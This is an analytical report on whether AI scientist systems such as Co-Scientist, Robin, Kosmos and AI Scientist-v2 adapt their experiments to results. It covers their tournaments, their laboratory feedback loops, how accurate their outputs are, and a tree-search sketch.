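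In the published validations, the co-scientist therefore performed generate-and-rank search, and humans ran any longer cycle of experiments. This conclusion is based on Google's descriptions, prompts and pseudocode, because the full source code isn't public. It also fits Nature Asia's report that the Co-Scientist and Robin teams both designed their systems to collaborate with researchers, with a scientist always in the loop.

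### What the "adaptive planner" adapts

Google DeepMind's May 2026 announcement calls the Supervisor an "adaptive planner", which seems to contradict this verdict. The description is reasonable if it refers to computation, since the Supervisor breaks a research goal into tasks and changes how often each agent runs as the tournament develops. Meares (2026), in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, similarly describes it as dividing up the goal, allocating resources and coordinating agents that work in parallel.

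If rewritten hypotheses keep beating new ones in a search for Ash's eye drug, the Supervisor can order more rewrites. This adaptation may improve the final list. FunSearch also uses earlier scores to decide what to work on next, but it gets those scores by running programs, while the Supervisor's statistics come from reviews and debates about untested drugs.

The Supervisor assigned agents to work on hypotheses, while people planned the laboratory work. To plan experiments adaptively, it would have to respond to results such as those from the first leukaemia tests, for example by looking for drugs related to binimetinib because binimetinib worked, or by requesting a test of why pravastatin failed. In the published project, it had finished ranking the candidates before the oncologists chose the five drugs, and nobody reported giving it the test results before the search for new drugs.

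Gottweis and colleagues suggest that Co-Scientist could in future be connected to an automated laboratory, forming a closed loop in which it generates hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. They also list learning from experimental feedback among future improvements. Such feedback could be especially useful because few negative results are published, so the present system often can't find other scientists' failed attempts.

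### Later versions and laboratory feedback

The public tool that Google announced in May 2026 keeps the original design. Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* describes an interview about the research goal, a run that can last several hours, and a list of proposals ranked by Elo and sorted into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". The instructions include no step for uploading the results of a proposed experiment. Because a user can ask why something would fail, a scientist could start a new run after an unsuccessful test, but would have to supply the result.

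Google offers computational experiments in a separate tool, Computational Discovery. Tech Times reports that it uses AlphaEvolve and a system called Empirical Research Assistance to generate and score thousands of versions of a program. Because the tools are separate, a success from Computational Discovery shouldn't count as evidence that the hypothesis tournament learns from experiments, even though Google sells both under the name Gemini for Science.

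*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes an extended research version of Co-Scientist that came closer to working in a loop with a laboratory. The team connected it to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases, to look for a safer way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material with important similarities to the target, but the team still had to confirm its atomic structure.

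According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, this recipe went through 25 rounds of human feedback, and people led the materials work. If they told Co-Scientist what the reactor had produced and it changed the recipe in response, the process was adaptive, even though people passed on the results. That would clearly distinguish it from the leukaemia project. The use of a reactor doesn't show that this happened, because all 25 rounds could have been comments on a written recipe before any experiment.

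In other results from the August version, Co-Scientist suggested recipes for three semiconductor films that worked on the first attempt. This is a good test of its suggestions, but it doesn't show whether the system can learn from earlier results. Co-Scientist also predicted how engineered bacteria would spread at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched the researchers' unpublished measurements, but the system didn't have to choose the next experiment.

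Its computer science project is a stronger candidate for adaptive planning without human help. TechFeed describes this work as fully autonomous, and Schmidgall and colleagues report that the system discovered a way to organise extra computation that beat six frontier models on a medical benchmark. A program can score such designs without waiting for a laboratory. Classifying the search would require checking whether the system used those scores to choose which design to test next, or only to choose which finished design to keep.

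In a separate Google project with the chemistry company Molecule.one, which didn't use the Co-Scientist tournament, results from one batch of laboratory experiments affected the next. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's Maria system planned 384 experiments for a new reaction, with changes from human chemists. Almost all used two ingredients that turned out to be incompatible, but one experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. After the human chemists discovered the incompatibility, they and the AI systems replaced that ingredient and adjusted the conditions for the next batch, where 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. A final batch tested a simpler version of the process in a single container, and six of seven attempts worked.

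## Robin: ranked drug candidates and one round of feedback from the laboratory

Robin ranks untested ideas in tournaments, much as Google's Co-Scientist does. In its main study, however, Robin received laboratory results before it proposed more drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a major cause of blindness.

Robin coordinates three other agents. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them.

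### From the name of a disease to a shortlist

Robin started with only the name of the disease. It wrote general questions for Crow to answer, reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage. For each mechanism, Crow wrote a report on an assay that could test drugs against it. The judge compared the reports in pairs.

The winning report was about the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells engulf and digest worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensitive cells, a process called phagocytosis that works poorly in people with AMD. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.

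Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the judge ranked them. According to the preprint, the team then tested the top five: exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, a combination of AICAR and TUDCA, and Y-27632. Y-27632 is a laboratory compound that blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

The team treated RPE cells with each drug for an hour, then added beads that light up in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has taken in. Three hours later, they measured the light from individual cells. Finch's analysis showed that Y-27632 had increased phagocytosis, and a human analysis of the same data confirmed this.

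Rodriques and colleagues say this first round included ten drugs, but the preprint's main text describes five. The preprint's list of materials contains 21 compounds, which would fit two rounds of ten treatments, since one treatment combines AICAR and TUDCA. Five treatments followed by ten would account for only 16. The team may therefore have tested more drugs early on than the main text describes.

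### How the judge ranked the candidates

For lists of up to 25 ideas, Robin compared every possible pair, so ranking the ten mechanisms took 45 comparisons. For longer lists, it picked 300 pairs at random. A list of 30 drugs has 435 pairs, so the judge compared about 69% of them, and each drug was compared 20 times on average. Robin turned the wins and losses into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model.

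Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used their choices to write the judge's prompt. The prompt gives the highest priority to existing evidence that a drug will work. It also favours drugs with a good safety record, and rewards novelty only if the science is plausible and the drug seems reasonably safe.

Ghareeb and colleagues found that an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Ten drugs picked at random from a list of 30 would include an average of 3.3 of the experts' choices. The agreement is substantial, but Gemini wrote the judge's prompt to imitate expert choices, and the preprint doesn't mention testing it on a separate set of comparisons. Experts can also be wrong about what will work, as Si and colleagues found with AI research ideas.

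When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the experts seem to have found many of the pairs hard to choose between. The judge could still be biased despite being more consistent.

As with Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs, the laboratory results provide little evidence of how accurately Robin ranked the drugs, because the team reports no tests of low-ranked ones.

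### RNA sequencing and a second list of drugs

After the first tests, Robin recommended RNA sequencing of cells treated with Y-27632 to measure the activity of thousands of genes. Birch's staff would do something similar to look for the mechanism after a successful drug test. The team ran the experiment, and Finch analysed the data eight times because its results can vary between runs.

The gene ABCA1 was three times as active in the treated cells as in untreated ones. It encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, and RPE cells need it to stay healthy. Ghareeb and colleagues caution that some of the changes in gene activity may occur with any large increase in phagocytosis, rather than being specific to Y-27632.

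Robin also used the results of the first round of drug tests to write a second list of candidates, and the team tested ten of them. The strongest was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved to treat glaucoma.

It isn't entirely clear whether the RNA results influenced the second list. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* describes the list as building on them. But Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin used the data from the first drug tests, and the preprint also describes the ripasudil proposal as drawing on first-round results. If that is right, the ABCA1 discovery didn't affect which drugs the team tested next.

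Finch found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint mentions one extra step in the human analysis, which subtracted a small amount of background light. That can't explain the lower figure, because subtracting the same background from treated and untreated cells would make the ratio larger. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article about the version published in *Nature*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, much closer to the human result.

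It also reports a nearly twofold increase for Y-27632 in the first round. Those figures don't show that ripasudil was stronger, although comparisons between separate experiments are unreliable. The preprint reports that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but the team tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Robin found a second active drug than that this drug works better than Y-27632.

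Errors like the 7.5-fold figure matter more in an adaptive process than in a single ranking. If Robin had written a third list, an exaggerated result for ripasudil could have led it to propose more ROCK inhibitors and fewer other promising drugs.

### What people decided

Rodriques and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Robin had generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses autonomously. The preprint shows a larger role for people:

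| Decision | Robin's contribution | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | None | Chose dry AMD |
| Material for the cells to engulf | Suggested labelled pieces of light-sensitive cells | Used beads, because they were available |
| Type of cell | Suggested cells from patients or a standard cell line | Used the cell line |
| Drugs to test | Ranked the candidates | Took the top five, then ten from the second list |
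| Doses | Gave only an outline of the experiment | Took doses from the literature, using the highest if there were several |
| Data analysis | Wrote and ran the code | Chose the type of analysis and wrote detailed instructions |
| When to stop | None | Stopped when they had a satisfactory candidate |

A drug could help RPE cells swallow the beads used in the tests without helping them clear the material they normally digest in the eye. The cell line is also only a model of RPE cells in a living person, although the team later reported validation in human RPE stem cells. Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

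The instructions for Finch were also quite specific. For the drug tests, they recommended a way to exclude dead cells and debris, explained how to correct for differences between plates, and named a statistical test. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch relies heavily on such expert instructions for reliable results.

Practical limits helped keep the number of rounds small. After the cells had covered the bottom of their wells, the team left them for another seven days before each drug test. The whole project took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to submission of the paper.

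### Applying the four questions

The ranking within each round is generate-and-rank search because no new experimental results arrive while the judge compares candidates in the tournament. This is also true of the second round. The first round's results could influence which drugs Robin proposed, but they were already available when the second ranking began.

Robin's recommendation of RNA sequencing was adaptive in at least one respect, because it was for Y-27632, a drug that had just worked. Robin would probably have named fingolimod if that drug had worked instead. The choice of method may not have depended on the results, since RNA sequencing is a standard way to study almost any active drug. People decided to follow the recommendation.

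The step from the first list to the second was probably adaptive too, because the results went into the system and the new list included a drug with the same target as the earlier success. The workflow required a new list of drugs, o4-mini proposed the candidates, Claude ranked them, and people selected ten for testing.

Neither ranking shows any sign of lookahead. The judge is prompted to pick the drug most likely to succeed in the experiment and eventually become a treatment, with no mention of what the team would learn if the drug failed or which later experiments a result would make possible. Murphy likewise classes Robin among systems that choose by language-model judgement and support from the literature, without a measure of expected information.

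Testing ripasudil provided useful information about the mechanism. Y-27632 might have worked by affecting something other than ROCK, so success with a second ROCK inhibitor makes ROCK inhibition a more likely explanation. A scientist using lookahead could have chosen ripasudil partly for this reason, while Robin's judge could choose it just because it had good evidence and an established safety record.

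Robin therefore used generate-and-rank search within each round and greedy adaptive planning between rounds. Robin adapted little, since one set of drug tests led to one follow-up assay and one new list of candidates.

Most of the other examples in the preprint have no adaptive step. Ghareeb and colleagues ran Robin on ten other diseases, including glaucoma and coeliac disease, and published ranked lists of drugs without testing them. In the released code, analysing laboratory data is an optional final stage. Without this stage, Robin works like Ash up to the point where Ash starts its experiments.

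### Replacing the agent with a fixed notebook

In the version of Robin used for the dry AMD study, a language model agent chose which tool to call next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always called the tools in the same order. They therefore replaced it with a notebook (code that a user runs step by step) to make Robin more stable and easier to use.

The team found that the agent's sequence of steps varied so little that ordinary code could take over the job. This is evidence that the agent was not deciding what to do next based on its results. If it had been, the sequence should sometimes have changed. For example, a weak result might have led it to check the dose, repeat a test or return to the second-best assay.

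A fixed sequence of steps can still be adaptive, as it was in the 2004 robot scientist. Robin's notebook fixes the order of literature search, proposal, ranking and analysis, but the resulting drug candidates can depend on the laboratory results.

The agent's repetitive behaviour also doesn't show that it couldn't plan, because the task had an obvious order. Robin needed an assay before it could propose drugs to test in it, and data before it could run an analysis. A better test would be to give the agent a result that makes the usual next step a bad choice, such as a drug that kills most of the cells, and see whether it chooses a different step.

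### How obvious the idea was

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review that covers Robin, notes a general debate about how novel such systems' findings are. In Robin's case, critics pointed to earlier proposals to use ROCK inhibitors for AMD. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who wasn't involved in the study, told Tran that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis".

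The main parts of the idea were already public. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform Reveals Inducers of Photoreceptor Outer Segments Phagocytosis*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had screened for drugs that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. The preprint cites a 2021 paper in which Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann restored phagocytosis in defective RPE cells by blocking ROCK. Robin's literature search had also found a paper reporting that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human RPE cells that do it poorly.

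Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that others had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye. They claim only that Robin was the first to propose them for dry AMD on the basis of their effect on phagocytosis. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, told Tran that the two forms have different genetic risk factors and diverge substantially as they progress.

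The team also said the hypothesis would have been very hard to reach without its AI agents. This claim is difficult to check, because people often find a connection obvious once someone has pointed it out. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, welcomed comments that the idea was "obvious in retrospect", because they meant people found it believable. But the team accepted that the idea was not a "move 37", a reference to a surprising and successful move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

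The narrower claim of novelty could be correct even if the laboratory feedback contributed nothing to it. Robin proposed a ROCK inhibitor for dry AMD in the first round, before anyone had run an experiment, so the feedback can only have helped with the choice of ripasudil.

### Whether ripasudil needed the first result

The simplest way to find out would be to check whether ripasudil was among the first 30 candidates, but the preprint names only the ones that the team selected for testing. The code release includes a notebook with a full example of drug proposal and data analysis. That is a good place to look for the rest, although the example run may differ from the one behind the paper.

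Without any laboratory feedback, Robin ranked five ROCK inhibitors among its top ten drugs for glaucoma: netarsudil, Y-27632 and ripasudil in the top three, and fasudil and KD025 below them. Ripasudil already treats glaucoma, however, so it is an easier suggestion for that disease than for dry AMD.

There is also weak evidence that ripasudil was missing from the first list for dry AMD. The judge's prompt strongly favours drugs with established clinical safety, and ripasudil is an approved eye drug, while Y-27632 is a laboratory compound. If both had been on the list, ripasudil might well have ranked in the top five. But the prompt gives even more weight to direct evidence, and Y-27632 had already worked in RPE cells.

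Even if ripasudil wasn't on that list, Robin might have found it without any experiments by generating more lists. If, for example, one in five first-round lists would include it, ten new lists would have an 89% chance of including it at least once. The judge would still have to rank it highly enough for someone to test it.

No new laboratory work is needed to settle whether the experimental results helped Robin find ripasudil. A tester could generate the second list 20 times with the real results, 20 times after a false report that fingolimod had worked and Y-27632 had not, and 20 times with no results. If ripasudil appeared much more often with the real results, they had helped Robin find it, but if it appeared equally often in all three sets, the second round was effectively another draw from the same generator. Ghareeb and colleagues don't report a test like this.

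For now, it seems most likely that the success of Y-27632 raised the chance that Robin would propose ripasudil, but that a larger literature search could also have found it.

KL001, the experimental compound behind the circadian mechanism that the team reported in 2026, isn't clearer evidence of adaptation. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had previously proposed it for AMD. It was already in the 2025 preprint's list of compounds, so its inclusion in the *Nature* paper doesn't show that Robin made another round of proposals after the preprint. Its mechanism also has no obvious connection to the success of Y-27632, so Robin could have proposed it without seeing that result.

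## Kosmos: choosing the next analysis of a fixed dataset

Robin received laboratory results once before it proposed more drugs. Its successor, Kosmos, can respond to new results about twenty times in one run, but those results all come from analysing a dataset that people collected beforehand, so Kosmos can't adapt the experiments that produced it. The published evidence suggests that Kosmos does adapt its analyses to what it finds.

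### One run, cycle by cycle

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. Mitchener and colleagues describe a repeating cycle:

1. Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel. Each goes either to an agent that searches the literature or to one that analyses the data by writing and running code.
2. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, the "structured world model".
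3. It queries this record and proposes tasks for the next cycle.

The cycle repeats until Kosmos judges that it has met the objective. Scientists can't intervene during the run.

In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses, executing 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature searches, reading 1,500 papers. That is about 250 lines per analysis and about 40 papers per search. At ten tasks per cycle, these 202 tasks take just over 20 cycles.

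In a 20-cycle run, earlier results can influence 19 batches of tasks, compared with four batches in the gene-testing experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

### Following a lead in the brain-cooling data

In one test, Kosmos analysed unpublished data from a study in which researchers activated neurons that lower body temperature in mice. Mice that cooled down had smaller brain injuries than control mice, while mice that received the same treatment in a heated enclosure did not benefit. The dataset gave the levels of many chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, and Kosmos had to find changes that might explain the protection.

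Kosmos first ran a pathway enrichment analysis, which checks whether the chemicals that changed belong to the same metabolic pathway more often than expected by chance. The strongest result was for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

Kosmos then examined nucleotides in detail. In the cooled brains, levels of their precursors had fallen, while levels of several finished nucleotides had risen. This fits nucleotide salvage, in which cells recycle parts of broken-down nucleotides. A literature search found that salvage saves energy when cells are cold or short of oxygen.

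Cells can also make nucleotides from scratch, so Kosmos tested that explanation too. It reasoned that if new synthesis had caused the increase, nucleotide levels should rise and fall with those of the raw materials. It found no strong correlation and concluded that salvage was more likely. The researchers had also suggested salvage, but hadn't tried to rule out new synthesis.

The objective didn't mention nucleotides, so the enrichment result probably directed the later analyses toward them. If it had pointed to fats, Kosmos might have concentrated on fats instead. However, the published chain leaves out much of the work. Experts also checked statements from this dataset about carnosine, betaine and the fats in cell membranes. Kosmos could run up to ten tasks per cycle, so it might have examined nucleotides whatever the enrichment analysis found.

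A run on ageing mouse brains gives better evidence that results changed the next step. Kosmos had to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where signs of Alzheimer's disease appear early, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. It found that the gene Atp10a was unusually active in these neurons in old mice. It then searched the literature and found that the gene encodes a flippase, a protein that moves certain fats to the inner side of a cell's membrane.

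Kosmos next found that Atp10a becomes less active with age and tested whether other flippases compensate. They didn't, because nine others had also become less active. Kosmos then proposed that the loss of flippases exposes an "eat me" signal on the neurons. It checked the brain's immune cells and found that genes for responding to this signal had become more active.

The objective mentioned neither flippases nor immune cells, so earlier results probably supplied these details in the later analyses. The published flowchart shows only representative hypotheses, which people selected after the run. Even so, a list of analyses fixed in advance would be unlikely to include this sequence.

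Other changes of direction are less informative. In a study of heart scarring, one statistical method failed because of problems with the data format, and Kosmos switched to another. But the user had named both methods in the instructions, so Kosmos might have used the second one anyway.

### Adapting analyses and adapting experiments

No further analysis of the dataset could settle whether the cooled brains had made new nucleotides, because it recorded the level of each chemical at only one moment, 30 minutes after the researchers activated the neurons. A chemical's level doesn't show how fast cells are making or using it, just as the water level in a bath with an open drain doesn't show how fast the tap is running.

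Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that a definite answer would require measurements of flux, the rate at which material moves through a pathway. A laboratory could obtain these by giving new mice a labelled nutrient and tracking the label over time, but Kosmos had no way to order that experiment.

Information theory expresses this limit precisely. Let θ be the true explanation, D the dataset and f(D) the result of an analysis. Then

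I(θ; f(D)) ≤ I(θ; D)

where I is the expected information gain about θ. One analysis can't reveal more about θ than the dataset contains, and neither can 166 of them together. If salvage and new synthesis would produce nearly the same chemical levels, I(θ; D) is close to zero, so even the best analysis would reveal almost nothing. A new measurement D′ can raise the limit to I(θ; D, D′).

Each analysis still counts as a computational experiment. But a reasoner with unlimited computing power would need to choose only new measurements carefully, not analyses, because it could see everything in the dataset D at once.

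Another Kosmos run used data from a project in which materials scientists had used an algorithm to choose the conditions for making solar cells. The algorithm used the results of each round to suggest the conditions for the next. Kosmos received the data afterwards, so it could adapt its analyses but not the experiments. It correctly identified humidity during the heating stage as the most important single factor, and found a previously unreported link between solvent vapour and electrical current, which the researchers confirmed.

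Repeated analysis of one dataset also increases the risk of mistaking chance patterns for discoveries. If each of 166 analyses included one test at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects existed, about eight tests would appear significant. A chance pattern will usually disappear in independent data from a new experiment, but another analysis of the same data may find it again.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked for this problem in three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos. One hypothesis linked the activity of five DNA-damage genes before irradiation to cells' later response. The data covered only four cell lines, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. A 12-gene signature for prostate cancer recurrence did better than about 98% of random signatures on one measure but only about 63% on another.

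The best result concerned the gene CDO1, whose activity before irradiation predicted part of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well, and Nusrat and Nusrat consider this hypothesis well supported. But in a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 would meet that standard. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching them all, a correlation this strong isn't surprising. The audit used the same data as Kosmos, so it couldn't show whether the pattern would appear in new cells.

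The flippase finding received a stronger check. The team found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in mouse data from another research group, and a similar trend in human data. People had to supply these datasets because Kosmos couldn't retrieve public data by itself.

### Accuracy of the reports

To measure accuracy, experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They tried to reproduce the data analyses and looked for support in the literature. For statements that combined or interpreted findings, they judged whether the conclusion followed from the context.

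| Type of statement | Number checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The numbers in the middle column are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and total. With just 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for that type could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

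Mitchener and colleagues suggest that synthesis was less accurate because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. This tendency could also affect which analyses it chooses. If a summary in the shared record overstates a weak correlation, Kosmos may spend the next cycle investigating it.

The team acknowledges that the accuracy figures don't measure how well Kosmos chose what to analyse. A run could score 100% by reporting true but useless correlations.

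In a diabetes study, Kosmos scored 7,925 genetic variants and then focused on the region around the highest-scoring one. The team reports that high-scoring variants more often had laboratory evidence of a protein binding at their location, and treats this as confirmation that the scores were sensible. But Kosmos had awarded points for that same evidence, so the check is circular.

### Why more cycles produce more findings

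Collaborating scientists rated the output at cycles 5, 10 and 20. The number of findings they considered valuable grew with the number of cycles. They estimated that the work in a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average, roughly twice their estimate for cycle 5. The first five cycles therefore accounted for about as much of this estimated work as the next fifteen.

The number of findings could grow linearly even if Kosmos chose tasks without using earlier results. If each task had a 5% chance of producing a valuable finding, regardless of what came before, then ten tasks per cycle would produce an expected total of 2.5 findings by cycle 5, 5 by cycle 10 and 10 by cycle 20. Adaptation could also produce linear growth if better task choices made up for the easiest findings running out.

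Kosmos developer Andrew White gave reasons to expect both effects in a January 2026 interview (Latent Space, *Automating Science*, 2026). He said that even a far better model could propose only a slightly cleverer first experiment and would then need new information. He also said the easy way for AI to outperform people is to try more ideas faster.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, could separate the two effects. One version of Kosmos could choose all 200 tasks at the start, and another could propose each batch from shuffled summaries. Only the developers could make these changes. At the launch price of $200 per run, 20 runs of each version and 20 normal runs would cost $12,000.

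Mitchener and colleagues report no ablation of this kind, although they describe the world model as the core advancement in Kosmos. The closest evidence is an anecdote in the notes to the Latent Space interview that early attempts using only literature didn't work and that the breakthrough came from adding data analysis to the loop. This suggests that Kosmos needed new results, but not that it had to use one result to choose the next analysis.

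The paper's repeated trials don't settle the question either. For two discoveries, the team gave the data analysis agent a finished claim and asked it to test the claim five times. In both cases, all five attempts on the original data supported the claim. This shows the agent could reproduce the analysis, but it didn't have to decide what to investigate.

The team also repeated one entire run, on the wiring of animal brains, using models trained before the original study appeared. Kosmos found the same two main patterns. But its instructions covered the distributions of the measurements and the links between them, so it was likely to look for both patterns. Mitchener's team cautions that, in general, independent runs may not reach the same discoveries.

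The focus of preliminary runs on three other datasets varied with how people had prepared the data. Kosmos might have been responding to the data, but its own randomness could have had the same effect.

People also selected among the outputs. Rodriques and Hinks write that they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research. Choosing the best of these runs adds generate-and-rank search on top of Kosmos's adaptive process. The paper doesn't say how many runs the seven reported discoveries came from.

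In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the team preferred the report from cycle 8 because its story was more coherent. They rewrote that report's titles and summaries by hand, then generated a final report using analyses from all 35 cycles. In the solar-cell study, people added a warning to Kosmos's instructions about a calculation it had got wrong in an earlier attempt.

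### Applying the four questions

Kosmos's scaffold makes the results of each cycle available when the system proposes its next tasks. The flippase run suggests that these results affect which tasks it proposes. The 2025 version of Kosmos therefore probably performed adaptive experimental planning with computational experiments, though it did not do so with laboratory experiments.

Language models proposed the tasks within a cycle set by the scaffold. People chose the objective, prepared the data, and sometimes told Kosmos which methods to use.

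There is little evidence of lookahead. The paper describes no step that compares tasks by what they would make possible several cycles later. In the Alzheimer's study, Kosmos combined ten proteins into a score so it could estimate when their decline accelerated. This might reflect a short plan, since the score had little value by itself, but it could also be a familiar recipe, since fitting a line with a bend is common in data science.

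### Two meanings of "world model"

In the 2025 paper, the world model is a shared record of what the agents have found. The notes to the Latent Space interview compare it to a Git repository, which programmers use to store code and track changes. In May 2026, White and colleagues instead defined the world model as "the agent's predictions for the outcome of an experiment".

Birch might record that the first drug had no effect and that an image showed the drug inside the cells. It might predict that a certain gene's activity will probably halve if the drug blocks its target. Birch can choose its next experiment adaptively using only the record. To calculate expected information gain or compare plans several steps ahead, it also has to predict the results of experiments it hasn't run.

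A language model can make predictions from a record, so both definitions could describe the same system. But neither the paper nor the post reports how accurate such predictions are or shows Kosmos using them to choose between analyses. The new definition is therefore not evidence that Kosmos uses lookahead.

### The 2026 version and its links to laboratories

A single code-writing agent replaced the 2025 design. It can call subagents, for example to explore ten hypotheses at once. The language model has more control because a fixed cycle no longer determines when it must choose its next tasks. Users also have more influence over each choice because they can give feedback during the work.

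The new version of Kosmos can create data as well as analyse it. White and colleagues report that it has trained neural networks to predict how the human body breaks down drugs. In July 2026, they announced that Edison's staff and Kosmos had together developed a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents. If Kosmos used one trained model's score to decide what to train next, it was adapting experiments that generated new results. Classifying the project would require a record of who chose each training run.

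The new Kosmos can run a wider range of experiments than the 2025 version, but the published evidence about its choices is weaker. The flippase run used the old design, so it isn't evidence of how the new agent responds to results.

Kosmos is connected to laboratories mainly through drug companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Edison's platform could suggest next steps for wet-lab validation. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) announced Edison's partnership with the drug company Incyte and argued that every experiment should improve later decisions. Incyte's head of research, Pablo Cagnoni, said the partnership would use AI to "guide experimental design", according to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*.

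Edison Scientific later announced a similar agreement with Pfizer, under which Kosmos will build world models from public data and Pfizer's own data. In the announcement, Rodriques says that every experiment and clinical result will strengthen the system.

These statements describe plans for an adaptive process, but they don't report a case in which an assay result changed which assay Kosmos proposed next. Learning from every experiment could also mean improving a model's predictions while people continue to choose the experiments. The May 2026 post mentions a complete discovery campaign with a laboratory in the loop, but that campaign used Robin, not Kosmos.

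*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal across the field. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to Eve, a robot scientist with a direct connection to a laboratory. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system can identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. With a similar connection to a mouse laboratory, Kosmos could have requested the flux measurements that its brain-cooling dataset lacked.

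## AI Scientist-v2: a tree of machine-learning experiments

Unlike the 2025 version of Kosmos, The AI Scientist-v2 can produce the measurements it lacks. Most of its experiments involve training small neural networks, so it can write an experiment, run it and use the result without waiting for a laboratory.

The first version of the system planned up to five experiments and ran them in order, with each change to the code building on the one before. Yamada and colleagues found that this often made the research short-sighted. The second version keeps its experiments in a tree, so it can go back to an earlier one and continue from there in a different way.

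### How the tree grows

Each node in the tree is one experiment. It holds:

- a plan in words and the code that carries it out
- the error message, if the code crashed
- the running time and the measured results
- the plots and the code that drew them
- comments from a language model on the run, and from a vision-language model (which can read images) on the plots
- a status, either "buggy" or "non-buggy"

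To create a node, a language model writes the plan and the code, and the scaffold runs the code immediately. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If the code finishes, the system draws plots and the vision-language model checks them. The system also marks the node as buggy if a plot is misleading or lacks a legend, even if the experiment worked.

The scaffold then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and has the language model fix the error. Otherwise, it uses best-first search, in which a language model picks the most promising working node based on measured results, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. The system then identifies the biggest problem with that experiment and writes an improved version as a new node.

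Some nodes have a special purpose. Hyperparameter nodes try different training settings, such as the learning rate. Ablation nodes remove or change one part of the method. Replication nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds. Aggregation nodes combine the results of those repeats into averages and plots without running a new experiment.

### The four stages

The system grows a separate tree in each of four stages. The last column gives the node limit in the trial that produced the system's peer-reviewed paper.

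| Stage | Purpose | When it ends | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version working | The code runs without errors | 21 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Find good settings | Training is stable and works on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | Test the main idea | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Find out which parts matter | The budget runs out | 12 |

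Lu and colleagues also say that before stage 2 can end, the new code must beat a baseline on measures that a language model chose before the experiments began.

At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best node. That node becomes the root of the next tree, and the system abandons the other branches. With the settings from the trial, the whole search looks roughly like this:

```
root = empty
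for stage, budget in [(1, 21), (2, 12), (3, 12), (4, 12)]:
    tree = [root]
    while budget remains and the stage has not met its goal:
        for each of several parallel workers:
            if a buggy node is within the debug depth of 3:
                parent = that node          # debug probability 1.0
                task = fix the error
            else if stage is 2 or 4:
                parent = root
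                task = change a setting (2) or remove a part (4)
            else:
                parent = working node that a language model rates best
                task = improve the experiment
            child = new plan and code for the task
            run child for up to 1 hour, then plot and check the results
            mark child as buggy or non-buggy and add it to tree
    root = node that a language model rates best
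    repeat root with new random seeds and combine the results
```

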